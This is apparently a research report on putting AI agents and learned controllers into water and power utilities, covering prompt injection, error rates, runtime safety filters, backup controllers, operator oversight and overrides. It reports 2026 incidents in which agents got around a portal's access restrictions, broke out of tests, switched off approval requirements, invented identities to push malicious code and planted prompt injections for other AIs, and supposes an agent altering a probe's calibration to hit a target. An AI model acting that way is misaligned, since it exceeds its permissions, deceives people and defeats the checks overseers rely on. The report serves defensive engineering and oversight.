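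*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) points out that most industrial tools of this kind read existing documents to produce new ones, so a false value in a supplier's data sheet could end up in a maintenance procedure that engineers trust. It found no earlier research that directly addressed injection into industrial documents, so there is little evidence on how often such an attack would work.

There is more evidence for agents in general. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which indirect prompt injection succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 about one time in four. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably resist it better. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though this is the company's assessment of its own product.

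One defence is to train models to give more weight to trusted instructions. Another is to process outside text separately, where it can't alter the agent's main instructions, but this makes it harder to combine information from different sources. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that the defences reduce the risk but don't solve the problem. Even a low success rate may be enough for a patient attacker. If each planted note has a 1 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

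### How often do language models get control tasks wrong?

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports tests on modular production systems, in which software can rearrange the steps of a manufacturing process. Users described 50 tasks in ordinary language, and agents planned the sequence of operations for each. In 88 percent of the tasks, the equipment carried out the plan and achieved the goal; the other six failed. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be between 76 and 94 percent.

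The results come from earlier papers collected in one work, so the models may be well behind today's. A factory module is also different from a waterworks. But a success rate of 88 percent would be far too low for unsupervised control. An agent that made 20 setpoint changes a day and got 12 percent wrong would make more than two mistakes daily.

Long tasks make small error rates more serious. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will fail about 18 percent of 20-step tasks. Agents can often notice and correct their errors, which lowers the failure rate. CISA recommends error checks that keep outputs within expected bounds.

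An agent may also wrongly conclude that it has succeeded. *PLCBench* notes that a PLC can accept a new value that has no effect on the process, or that the control program overwrites. An agent that checked only whether the PLC had accepted its command would report success in either case. To find out whether the chlorine level had changed, it would have to wait for the water to reach the probe and then take another reading.

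### When agents went beyond their task in 2026

Developers now treat unauthorised actions by an agent itself and criminal use of AI as separate dangers. OpenAI plans safeguards against both for GPT-6 Astra. Several incidents in 2026 show why developers make this distinction, although none of the published accounts describes an agent reaching a utility's control system.

| Case | Did agents reach real systems? | Safeguards |
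|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Yes | Unclear |
| Hugging Face, July | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | Yes, through an accidental internet connection | Cyber safeguards off |
| AISI's cyber tests, July | Yes, through permitted internet access | Cyber safeguards off |
| AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra | No, simulation only | Cyber safeguards off |

The Medicare case began during an internal test, when OpenAI asked an agent to research public medical spending in Australia. When a government statistics portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restrictions and opened non-public files, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

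An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal on 18 June, but OpenAI discovered the breach only on 11 August and told the government on 10 September. Australia's investigation will examine why the government's systems didn't detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A utility with little monitoring could similarly miss an agent that exceeded its authority.

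In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed a breach carried out by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

Anthropic found four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Some models may therefore have believed that real organisations were part of the exercise. This makes the incidents weaker evidence that the models would knowingly break a rule, but the incidents still involved real organisations' systems.

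The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed agents internet access in its July tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also planted prompt injections for other AI systems to read, so one misbehaving agent could direct others.

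AISI says the agents were persistently trying to complete their assigned task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking its limits, but agents also broke limits when they had what they needed to finish the task. A utility could set an impossible task by accident. If a broken chlorine probe always reads 0.8, an agent told to bring the reading to 1.0 can't do so by adding chlorine. It should report the fault, but if it has access to the probe's calibration, it might change that instead.

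AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. The model completed attacks on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security. It still did so occasionally after AISI made the limits explicit. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The model may have behaved differently because it recognised signs of a simulation.

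The 29.2 percent rate is a poor estimate for an assistant that reads pump manuals, because AISI was testing hacking with safeguards off. OpenAI's simulation of ordinary programming work produced far fewer problems. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 50 tasks a day, that would be roughly one a month. The flagged actions included bypassing a safeguard on a live service and switching off an approval requirement, both of which would be serious at a plant. But these were programming tasks, and an agent with fewer tools would have fewer ways to cause trouble.

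### Useful for diagnosis and training, but not for safety decisions

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partners judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for control systems. Their main reason is that AI can make up a plausible but false answer. They also warn that AI may be too slow for some control tasks. The guidance gives no error rates, and models have improved since it was published.

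The judgement still looks right, because safety equipment has to meet a standard that language models can't yet be shown to meet. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, even the lowest grade of safety function may fail at most one time in ten when needed, and the next grade at most one time in a hundred. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail from the records of similar relays, but a language model's failure rate depends on what it reads, and an attacker may be able to choose some of that text. A good average score in testing therefore doesn't establish how often the model would fail in an emergency.

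Tired operators also make mistakes, and a small utility may have nobody on duty who knows the equipment well. These are good reasons to give operators an assistant, but not to replace the separate probe and relay that cut power to a chlorine pump, because fatigue and misleading notes don't affect them.

Diagnosis is a better use. For the low-chlorine alarm, an assistant could search hundreds of pages of manuals and suggest a dirty probe, an empty chemical tank or a blocked pump. The operator can check each possibility, so a wrong suggestion might waste ten minutes. Claude recognised an unfamiliar industrial gateway near Monterrey, which suggests that models can help people understand equipment they don't know, including the people defending it.

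The same assistant would be much more dangerous if it labelled the alarm false and the operator silenced it without checking. The model's output would then have determined a decision that was formally the operator's. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear at the equipment. An assistant that lists the evidence for each suggestion, with the time and source of every reading, would make those checks easier.

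A language model could write training exercises for emergencies, such as a burst main during a heatwave, and change the scenario in response to the trainees' decisions. An experienced operator should review the exercises, because a trainee who learns a false procedure might use it in a real emergency. But an assistant used only for training needs no connection to the plant, so a mistake or a planted instruction can't directly move a valve.

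## How can an AI controller be held within safe limits?

Any AI that can send commands to equipment may eventually send a bad one. A pump scheduler may have a poor objective, a dosing model may face an unfamiliar storm, or an agent may misread a note. Engineers can limit the damage, even without knowing why the command was bad, by putting a simpler safeguard between the AI and the equipment. The table lists these measures from simplest to most elaborate.

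| Measure | What has to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits in the PLC | The range is right, and nobody has changed the PLC's program | Wrong values inside the range |
| Safety instrumented system | It shares nothing with the controller, and stopping is safe | Harm below the danger limit |
| Trusted backup controller | It takes over early enough to recover | Poor control far from the boundary |
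| Safety filter | The sensors and the plant model are accurate | Anything the filter's margin doesn't measure |

### Fixed limits

A PLC can hold a chlorine setpoint between, say, 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams per litre whatever the AI requests. It can also limit how fast the setpoint changes. Without a rate limit, the AI could move the setpoint from 0.5 to 1.5 and back every few minutes without leaving the range. With a limit of 0.1 milligrams per litre per hour, a mistaken move from 1.0 to 1.5 takes five hours, which gives staff some time to notice. Both limits take a few lines of code that an engineer can read and test.

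The range of values the controller may set has to include every value the plant might need, so it is usually wide. A coagulant limit of 100 milligrams per litre allows for the doses needed during a storm, but it also permits a gross overdose when the water is clear. Engineers could narrow the range by allowing doses above 30 milligrams per litre only when the water is cloudy, but the limit would then depend on the cloudiness meter's reading.

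CISA suggests that owners start with fixed safety thresholds and move towards anomaly detection as their processes mature. Anomaly detection could catch subtler faults, but it also misses some and raises false alarms, so owners should keep the fixed thresholds as a backstop.

### Keeping the safety system separate

A safety instrumented system protects against a bad AI command just as it does against an intruder's, provided it stays separate from the controller. A plant can lose that separation gradually. The two systems may come to share a power supply or a valve, or a technician may calibrate the chlorine probes of both with the same faulty solution. Installing AI gives engineers another reason to connect the systems, because the safety probe's readings would make useful training data. They can send the AI a one-way copy of those readings, but nothing on the AI's side should be able to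 reach the safety logic.

The controller and the safety system are much more likely to fail together if even a small share of their failures have a common cause. If each fails independently one time in 100, they fail together one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together more than one time in 1,000.

Running two copies of the same AI doesn't provide independence either. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on protecting autonomous systems, points out that duplicates remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components. For example, two copies of a dosing model trained without data from bad storms will make the same mistake during one.

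Stopping the equipment also has to be safe. Cutting power to a chlorine pump prevents an overdose, but untreated water will reach customers unless the plant also stops the flow. Opening a breaker protects a power line but cuts off customers or moves the load to other lines. CISA tells owners to update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. An AI that saves money by running equipment close to a limit may trigger more shutdowns, and staff who tire of the shutdowns may be tempted to disable the trip that causes them.

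### A backup controller that takes over near the boundary

The Simplex design pairs a capable controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor watches the plant and switches to the simple controller when the plant nears an unsafe condition. At a waterworks, the AI could schedule the pumps to save electricity, and the backup could be a rule that turns on every pump.

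It is difficult to decide when to switch to the backup. Suppose a tank must stay above 2.0 metres. During a three-hour evening peak, customers use water faster than the pumps can supply it, so the level falls by 0.2 metres an hour even with every pump running. At the start of the peak, the backup has to take over at 2.6 metres or higher. If it takes over then at only 2.2 metres, the level will still fall to 1.6 by the end of the peak. At four in the morning, when the pumps easily outpace demand, switching at 2.1 metres might be early enough.

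A controller's region of attraction is the set of conditions from which it can bring a system back to its target. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) proposes calculating this region while the system runs, using information gathered during design. A small utility could approximate this with a table of switching levels for each hour and season.

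The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the AI. If the AI regained control as soon as the level rose above 2.6 metres, the plant might switch back and forth all evening, so engineers would set a higher level for the return, such as 3.0 metres.

An attacker who takes over the AI's computer shouldn't be able to reach the backup controller. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of how physical systems survive faults and attacks, describes a version of Simplex called BlueBox that runs the two controllers on isolated hardware. The review adds that Simplex mainly protects the controller and its built-in software. If the level sensor is wrong or a pump has burnt out, the backup has the same problem as the AI. Simplex also doesn't stop the AI from wasting electricity or letting water go stale while the tank is comfortably full.

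### A filter that corrects each command

A safety filter leaves the AI in charge and adjusts individual commands. Let *h*(*x*) be the margin to a limit when the plant is in state *x*. For the tank, *h* is the water level minus 2.0 metres. Before it passes on a command, the filter predicts the next state and requires that

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − *g*) × *h*(present state)

where *g* is a number between 0 and 1. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the rule stops the next step from reducing the margin too quickly. Control engineers call *h* a control barrier function.

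Suppose the level is 3.0 metres and *g* is 0.2. The margin is 1.0 metre, so the next margin must be at least 0.8 metres and the next level at least 2.8 metres. The tank has a floor area of 100 square metres, and customers will use 50 cubic metres in the coming hour. The AI commands the pumps to deliver only 10 cubic metres because electricity is expensive. The tank would then lose 40 cubic metres and drop to 2.6 metres, so the filter raises the amount pumped to 30 cubic metres, the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

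In the following hour the level may fall to 2.64 metres, and after ten hours to about 2.11. The permitted drop shrinks as the tank nears its limit, so the level never reaches 2.0. With *g* set to 1, the filter would let the AI lower the level to 2.0 metres in one step, while a value close to 0 would barely let the AI lower it.

The correction works only if the prediction is accurate. If customers use 70 cubic metres instead of 50, the level falls to 2.6 despite the correction. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy of tightening the rule enough to cover disturbances and model errors up to a stated size. A filter that allowed for an extra 20 cubic metres of demand would pump 50 cubic metres, and the AI would save nothing in that hour.

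At least one available command also has to satisfy the rule. If the pumps can deliver only 20 cubic metres, the level will fall to 2.7 whatever the filter does. Engineers therefore have to check the rule against the plant's worst hours and, if necessary, require a fuller tank before the evening peak.

The filter also relies on an accurate sensor. If the level sensor reads 0.5 metres too high, the filter will hold the reading above 2.0 metres while the true level falls as low as 1.5. Raising the filter's minimum to 2.5 would cover an error of that size, but the utility would lose half a metre of usable storage. A float switch at 2.0 metres costs little and doesn't use the faulty sensor. Attackers can also falsify measurements, and *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) shows that this can disable a filter even if the attacker doesn't know which limits it enforces.

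A filter interferes less than Simplex because it can change part of a command instead of replacing the AI. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists two drawbacks. A filter can make commands chatter (jump rapidly back and forth) near the boundary, and it has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. The paper promotes a Simplex design, so it may give these drawbacks extra weight. Neither should matter much for a tank that needs one decision an hour, though an old PLC may be too slow for the calculation in a faster process.

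### A filter for a power grid

Commands to a power grid are harder to filter than commands to a tank because voltage and frequency respond quickly and every part of the network affects the rest. In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) designed a filter that is added to a grid's existing controllers and changes their commands only when voltage or frequency is at risk. A command may pass through several controllers before the voltage responds, so the filter uses both the distance to the safe limit and how fast that distance is shrinking.

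The researchers also checked the filtered system offline. Their software calculates a region that contains every state the grid could reach, given disturbances up to a stated size, and checks that the whole region lies within the limits, whereas simulation would cover only a few scenarios. They demonstrated this on two standard test grids.

The proof holds only while the grid behaves smoothly. Albustami and colleagues leave out the hard limits and switches of real equipment, so the proof would no longer apply if a generator hit its maximum output or a breaker opened. Such events are common in emergencies. The proof also requires an accurate model of the grid and disturbances no larger than assumed.

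### What the protections cost in experiments

*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates a year of pumping water to rooftop tanks in 20 tall buildings. The tanks also supply water for fighting fires. The paper's risk measure grows with the square of the tank's distance from half full, and with heavy power use.

Their own design runs a trusted controller in simulation alongside the AI. At every hour *t*, it requires that

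(AI's total risk up to *t*) ≤ (1 + λ) × (trusted controller's total risk up to *t*)

With λ at 0.4, the AI may take up to 40 percent more risk than the trusted controller would. If the AI's command would break this rule, the software moves that command towards the trusted controller's.

A simpler version of this check can fail because satisfying the rule in one hour may leave the tank in a condition where no command will satisfy it in the next. Yang and colleagues therefore hold back part of the risk allowance, and more of it when the real tank differs more from the simulated one. They prove that there is then always a permitted command.

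The table gives some of their results. A lower risk score is safer. The last column shows the score after the researchers added large random changes to demand.

| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst risk score | With unfamiliar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller, no forecast | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Predictive control with a learned forecast | $7,008 | 6.19 | 41.2 |
| Learned controller, no constraint | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.0 |
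| Constrained reinforcement learning | $6,584 | 4.60 | 7.68 |
| Protected AI, λ = 0.4 | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Protected AI, λ = 0.8 | $6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |

The unconstrained AI cut energy costs by 16 percent compared with the trusted controller, but its worst risk score was three times as high. The protected versions saved 6 and 9 percent and never broke their rule. Constrained reinforcement learning, in which the controller learns to respect a limit during training, saved 10 percent but broke the rule in some runs. Its constraint applied only to the average risk, so low risk on many days could offset very high risk on one.

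The guarantee is limited because it compares the AI with another controller and doesn't keep the tank above any particular level. When demand became unfamiliar, the trusted controller's score doubled, and the protected AI's score rose with it. The rule also adds up risk over time, so the AI can take more risk in the afternoon if it was careful in the morning. A utility would still want a fixed minimum level. The researchers scaled up water demand from a few university residence halls to represent tall buildings, so the savings are only a rough guide.

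Predictive control, a conventional method, had the worst risk score in the table when it relied on a learned forecast. Its score was 2.52 with an artificial forecast that had an average error of 3 percent, and 6.19 with the learned forecast, which had an average error of 5 percent. A conventional method is therefore not a safe backup if it depends on a forecast that fails in the same conditions as the AI.

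Results for power grids are hard to compare, partly because simulators often lack a standard way to count safety violations. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a shared set of five simulated tasks, from running power stations to supplying a data centre. Each task records safety violations separately from the reward, so researchers can see when a controller earns a high reward but has a poor safety record. In one task, the controller is rewarded for reducing energy losses in a local network, while the software separately counts breaches of the voltage limits.

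In this research, "safe" sometimes means only that the controller is penalised for exceeding a limit. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) starts with hard limits on current and voltage, then turns them into a weighted second objective because hard limits left the AI too little room to explore. A large enough saving could still outweigh the penalty for exceeding those limits, as it could with the penalty for draining a tank's reserve.

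A low violation rate may also depend on a protection that was active while researchers counted violations. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), the training software corrected actions that it predicted would break a voltage limit. The paper acknowledges that its low violation rate during training includes the effect of these corrections, so the rate doesn't show that the AI would be safe without them. A utility that bought such a controller would have to keep the correction step running.

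### When an attacker blocks the commands

A filter or backup controller can calculate the right command and still fail if the command never arrives. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) studied such a denial-of-service attack in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*. The attacker only blocks new commands for short periods, without altering any message, and the equipment meanwhile keeps following the last command it received.

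The researchers simulated the attack on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a small drone. They tested each system with one conventional controller and three learned ones. The learned controllers had an override that switched to a simple backup when the next step looked unsafe. An attacker that had learned when to block crashed all 12 combinations of system and controller in every trial, although one of them also crashed in 31 percent of runs with no attack.

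Haroon and colleagues prove that the minimum number of updates an attacker must block to make a system unsafe depends on how fast the system moves away from safety while it follows an old command. A balanced pole falls within about a second, but a water tank at 3.0 metres that loses 0.2 metres an hour with its pumps off takes five hours to reach 2.0 metres. A waterworks is therefore much less vulnerable to this attack than the pole. Grid voltage can change much faster than a tank's water level, so the attack is a more serious concern for power grids.

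The best protection is to put the filter and the backup in the PLC that drives the pumps, and to wire the level sensor directly to it. An attacker who blocks the network then cuts off only the AI, while the filter and backup keep working. If the protection has to run elsewhere, the PLC needs a timeout, like the keep-alive check on setpoints from the cloud. *Towards Provable Security in Industrial Control Systems Via Dynamic Protocol Attestation* (2024) suggests a timeout that triggers a fail-safe command.

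The same paper describes how a compromised device could use a protection to stop the plant from doing its job without breaking any limit. The device would keep sending forbidden commands, so that the equipment carries out only fail-safe commands. Operators therefore need a way to disconnect the device, and a fail-safe state that the plant can tolerate for hours.

### Commands that are safe alone and harmful together

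Most of these measures check one command or one limit at a time. Suppose a site has four pumps that each draw 150 kilowatts, and an electricity supply rated at 500 kilowatts. Any one pump can start safely, but all four together draw 600 kilowatts and may trip the supply, which stops every pump. A filter catches this only if engineers give it a margin for the whole site, such as 500 kilowatts minus the total load.

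Harm can also build up over time, even when every command follows the rule. In the filter example, ten permitted steps in a row used almost 90 percent of the tank's margin. If a large fire starts in the next hour, the crews have little more than the minimum reserve.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same gap in self-driving vehicles. Existing filters mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, and the paper adds a check that the vehicle can still finish its journey after a command. A water utility could similarly simulate the next 24 hours after each proposed command and reject any that would leave too little water for the evening peak. This catches only the combinations that the simulation includes. If two utilities draw on the same river or power line, neither filter will detect their combined effect.

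### Testing before the AI gets control

CISA recommends testing an AI controller first in simple simulations, where engineers can find and fix mistakes quickly, then in more realistic tests on equipment outside the live plant, and only then in production.

Simulation lets engineers test how an AI controller handles burst mains and failed sensors without hurting anyone. If the controller gets through 300 simulated storms without a failure, its failure rate in storms of that kind is probably below 1 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That estimate doesn't apply to storms unlike those in the simulator. Albustami and colleagues raise the same problem with ordinary grid controllers, which engineers validate almost entirely by simulating a handful of scenarios.

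In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real PLC to a simulated plant. The PLC receives artificial sensor signals and sends real commands, which the simulator uses to calculate the next readings. This can reveal faults that a pure simulation misses, such as a command that arrives too late or a level reported in centimetres when the PLC expects metres. The test still depends on an accurate model of the pipes and pumps, and it won't reveal a corroded valve at the real site.

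Engineers can then run the AI in parallel at the live plant without giving it control, as they would a retrained model. This tests it on real sensor noise and customer demand, but doesn't show the effects of its commands, because they aren't carried out. Suppose the AI recommends leaving the pumps off. The existing controller turns them on and keeps the tank at 3.0 metres, so an hour later there is still plenty of water and the AI makes the same recommendation. Each recommendation looks reasonable in the log, but if the AI had been in control for six hours, the tank would have fallen to 1.8 metres. Engineers can find this fault by feeding the recorded demand into a simulated tank that responds to the AI's commands.

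The protections need their own tests. Engineers can send the filter an absurd command, disconnect the level sensor and block the network, checing each time that the plant ends up in a safe state. Once the AI controls its first pump, they should count how often the filter corrects the AI's commands. Frequent corrections mean the plant's safety depends on the filter's sensor and model, and the engineers should find out why the corrections are happening before they let the AI control a second pump.

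## Can operators notice that the AI is failing and take over?

Utilities often count on a person to catch what the automatic protections miss. This succeeds only if the person notices the problem, understands it, decides what to do and acts in time, and if the manual controls work.

In Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?*, Mike Karl describes such a failure, though it involved no AI. In 2003 he was a trainee operator at a small water utility where a tank's level sensor had drifted, so the booster pumps never shut off and the tank overflowed. SCADA displayed an alarm, but nobody was watching the screen, and nobody had set the alarm to stop the pumps or call someone. A homeowner heard the water and phoned. Karl had to decide what to do without knowing how long the system could run with the boosters off, or what tank level kept enough water for fighting fires. He found construction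 documents but no operating levels, and his manager was also new.

### How much time does a person have?

A person can prevent harm only if

(time to notice) + (time to understand) + (time to decide) + (time to act) < (time until harm)

If an AI scheduler wrongly leaves the pumps off and the water level in a tank falls by 0.2 metres an hour, staff have five hours before it drops from 3.0 metres to the 2.0-metre minimum. An operator on call might take 10 minutes to see the alarm, 20 to understand it, 10 to decide what to do and 40 to drive to the pumps, a total of 80 minutes. But if nobody gets the alarm until the morning shift arrives eight hours later, the level will have fallen to 1.4 metres.

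A grid disturbance leaves operators no time to notice that the AI is failing and take over. In the July 2024 disturbance, the data centres disconnected 16 seconds after the first short circuit, too soon for operators to approve or prevent the disconnection.

| Situation | Time available | What a person can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Tank falling from 3.0 to 2.0 metres | 5 hours | Each change to the pumps |
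| Power line expected to overload this afternoon | Hours | One of several prepared plans |
| New output targets for power stations | 5 minutes | The limits and exceptions, but not every target |
| Short circuit on a power line | Well under a second | The protection settings, in advance |

Grid operators already use AI for the slower decisions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and leaves the choice entirely to them.

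The number of decisions can also make approval impractical. If K-water's software makes one decision for each of its eight processes at least every five minutes, that is at least 2,304 decisions a day. A person approving them all, day and night, would have less than 40 seconds for each.

A utility can instead require approval only for unusual actions. CISA suggests bringing in a person when a value crosses a safety threshold, when another sensor gives a conflicting reading or when the plant changes state. For example, the AI could move a chlorine setpoint between 0.9 and 1.1 milligrams per litre on its own but need approval to go outside that range. The plant has to rely on automatic limits for anything that happens too fast for a person to follow.

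### Do people catch bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two earlier experiments in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it in one experiment and 75 percent in the other. Most of those who followed it hadn't fully checked the diagnosis against the available readings.

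In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no automated aid or one of three. The simplest aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the repairs, and the most automated one carried out the repairs once the participant agreed. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. But participants were prone to automation bias with all three, so leaving the repairs to people didn't prevent it. Those who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to work without it.

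Making operators look at the evidence doesn't guarantee that they will notice a problem. In a second experiment, some participants looked at readings that contradicted the aid and still missed the conflict. Seeing the aid fail affected people more than seeing it work. A utility could therefore include deliberately wrong advice in its simulator training, so that operators don't first encounter it in an emergency.

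Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured how quickly people step in when automation misses something. In their experiment, 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software automatically moved aircraft out of each other's way, and for the other half it only highlighted pairs that might come too close. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts (an effect size of 0.46 standard deviations), though they resolved about as many. A 12-second delay wouldn't matter for a water tank, but in the July 2024 disturbance it would have used up most of the time before the demand disappeared.

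*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined the results of 18 experiments. According to Griffiths and colleagues' summary, it found that more automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people perform in a complex workplace like a control room.

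Real operators may do better than volunteers because they know the plant and are accountable for the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work. Of the nine that found bias, those that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it than the others. Many of the others used paid online workers, who had little reason to check carefully.

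The effort needed to correct an AI also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A control screen that accepts a recommendation with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it would encourage the same behaviour.

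However, expertise does not fully protect operators when automated advice is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe a study of airline-style decision aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots with the aids made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the advice was right, but fewer when it was wrong, even though they could feel how the aircraft was behaving.

Withholding advice would also have drawbacks. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), Abbas, Amazu and colleagues tested 47 people in a simulated chemical control room and report that AI support made the work feel easier and improved situational awareness. They also cite an experiment with 32 graduate students on a simulated nuclear task, in which a decision aid cut errors by 25 percent. These results show the benefit of good advice, but not how people respond to bad advice.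 *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which also simulated a chemical plant, recruited mostly master's students, with an average age of 25. Experienced operators might need the AI's help less and be better at spotting its mistakes.

### How quickly do manual skills fade?

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, but gives no measurements. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three experiments on a closely related problem, with 80 engineering students in each. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated wastewater plant. In the simplest version, they had to complete 13 steps in the right order within three minutes.

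A week later, some students practised the start-up again for about half an hour, some took a test on it and some rehearsed it mentally. A control group did nothing. After another week, everyone had to start the plant without help. All three kinds of refresher reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them most.

The students were beginners and the gap was only two weeks. An operator with 20 years' experience would probably forget more slowly, but might go a year without running an AI-controlled plant by hand. A new operator might never have done it. No published study appears to have measured how quickly utility staff lose these skills after AI takes over. Regular practice is a sensible precaution, and operators could get it by running one treatment line without the AI for a shift each month.

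Automation can also keep operators ready to intervene. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* points out that autopilots made long flights safer by sparing pilots hours of continuous attention. A lone operator on a night shift might similarly handle an emergency better if software has been doing the routine work.

### Fourteen false alarms a day

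An alarm can help tired operators notice a failure, but not if it goes off too often. A detector that checks the plant once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If 1 percent of them raise false alarms, operators get about 14 a day. Investigating each for 10 minutes would take nearly two and a half hours.

Suppose the plant has one real fault a month, and the detector always catches it. Over 30 days the operators get 432 false alarms and one true one. Someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 432 times out of 433. The operators would learn that the alarm means almost nothing, and the true one would look like all the others. CISA therefore tells owners to compare a detector's false positives with how often real problems happen.

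False alarms also add work. In the air traffic experiment, each one-point rise on a ten-point workload scale above a person's own average made them 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. An earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Engineers can remove many false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before alerting the operator. If the system checks once a minute, each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and errors are independent, three consecutive false alarms have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and would happen about once every two years. A real fault that lasts an hour would still alert the operator, but two minutes later. Errors often aren't independent, though. A dirty probe can give bad readings for hours, and then the rule doesn't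 help. A two-minute delay is also too long for a grid fault.

A separate meter helps more, because it can show that the probe is dirty. The alarm should show the readings that triggered it and suggest a first check, so that the operator can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. It also has to reach someone who can respond, which the alarm at Karl's utility did not.

### What a working override needs

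An operator who recognises a failure needs the authority to switch off the AI without asking a manager. Utilities have to grant this authority in advance, particularly if managers judge the shift by the energy the AI saves. The override also needs protection, because an intruder could use it to disrupt the plant. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, recommends limiting it to authorised operators, which works only if one is always on duty.

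The override can't depend on the AI or its network. A stop button on the vendor's web page is useless if the page freezes. A switch on the pump's panel that disconnects the pump from automatic control still works when the network is down, though somebody may have to drive there to use it.

Stopping an AI agent's program may not be enough. The UK's NCSC advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*.

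Operators who take over from an AI can easily forget the commands it has already sent. Suppose a scheduler loads a 24-hour pumping plan into the PLC at midnight, and an operator switches off the scheduler at nine in the morning. The PLC may keep following the plan for another 15 hours unless the override also deletes it. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for internet providers that would suit utilities too. Staff give a test agent several harmless simulated tasks and withdraw its permission halfway through. They then check independently that its queued actions stopped, that its login no longer works, and that any tasks it had handed to other programs ended.

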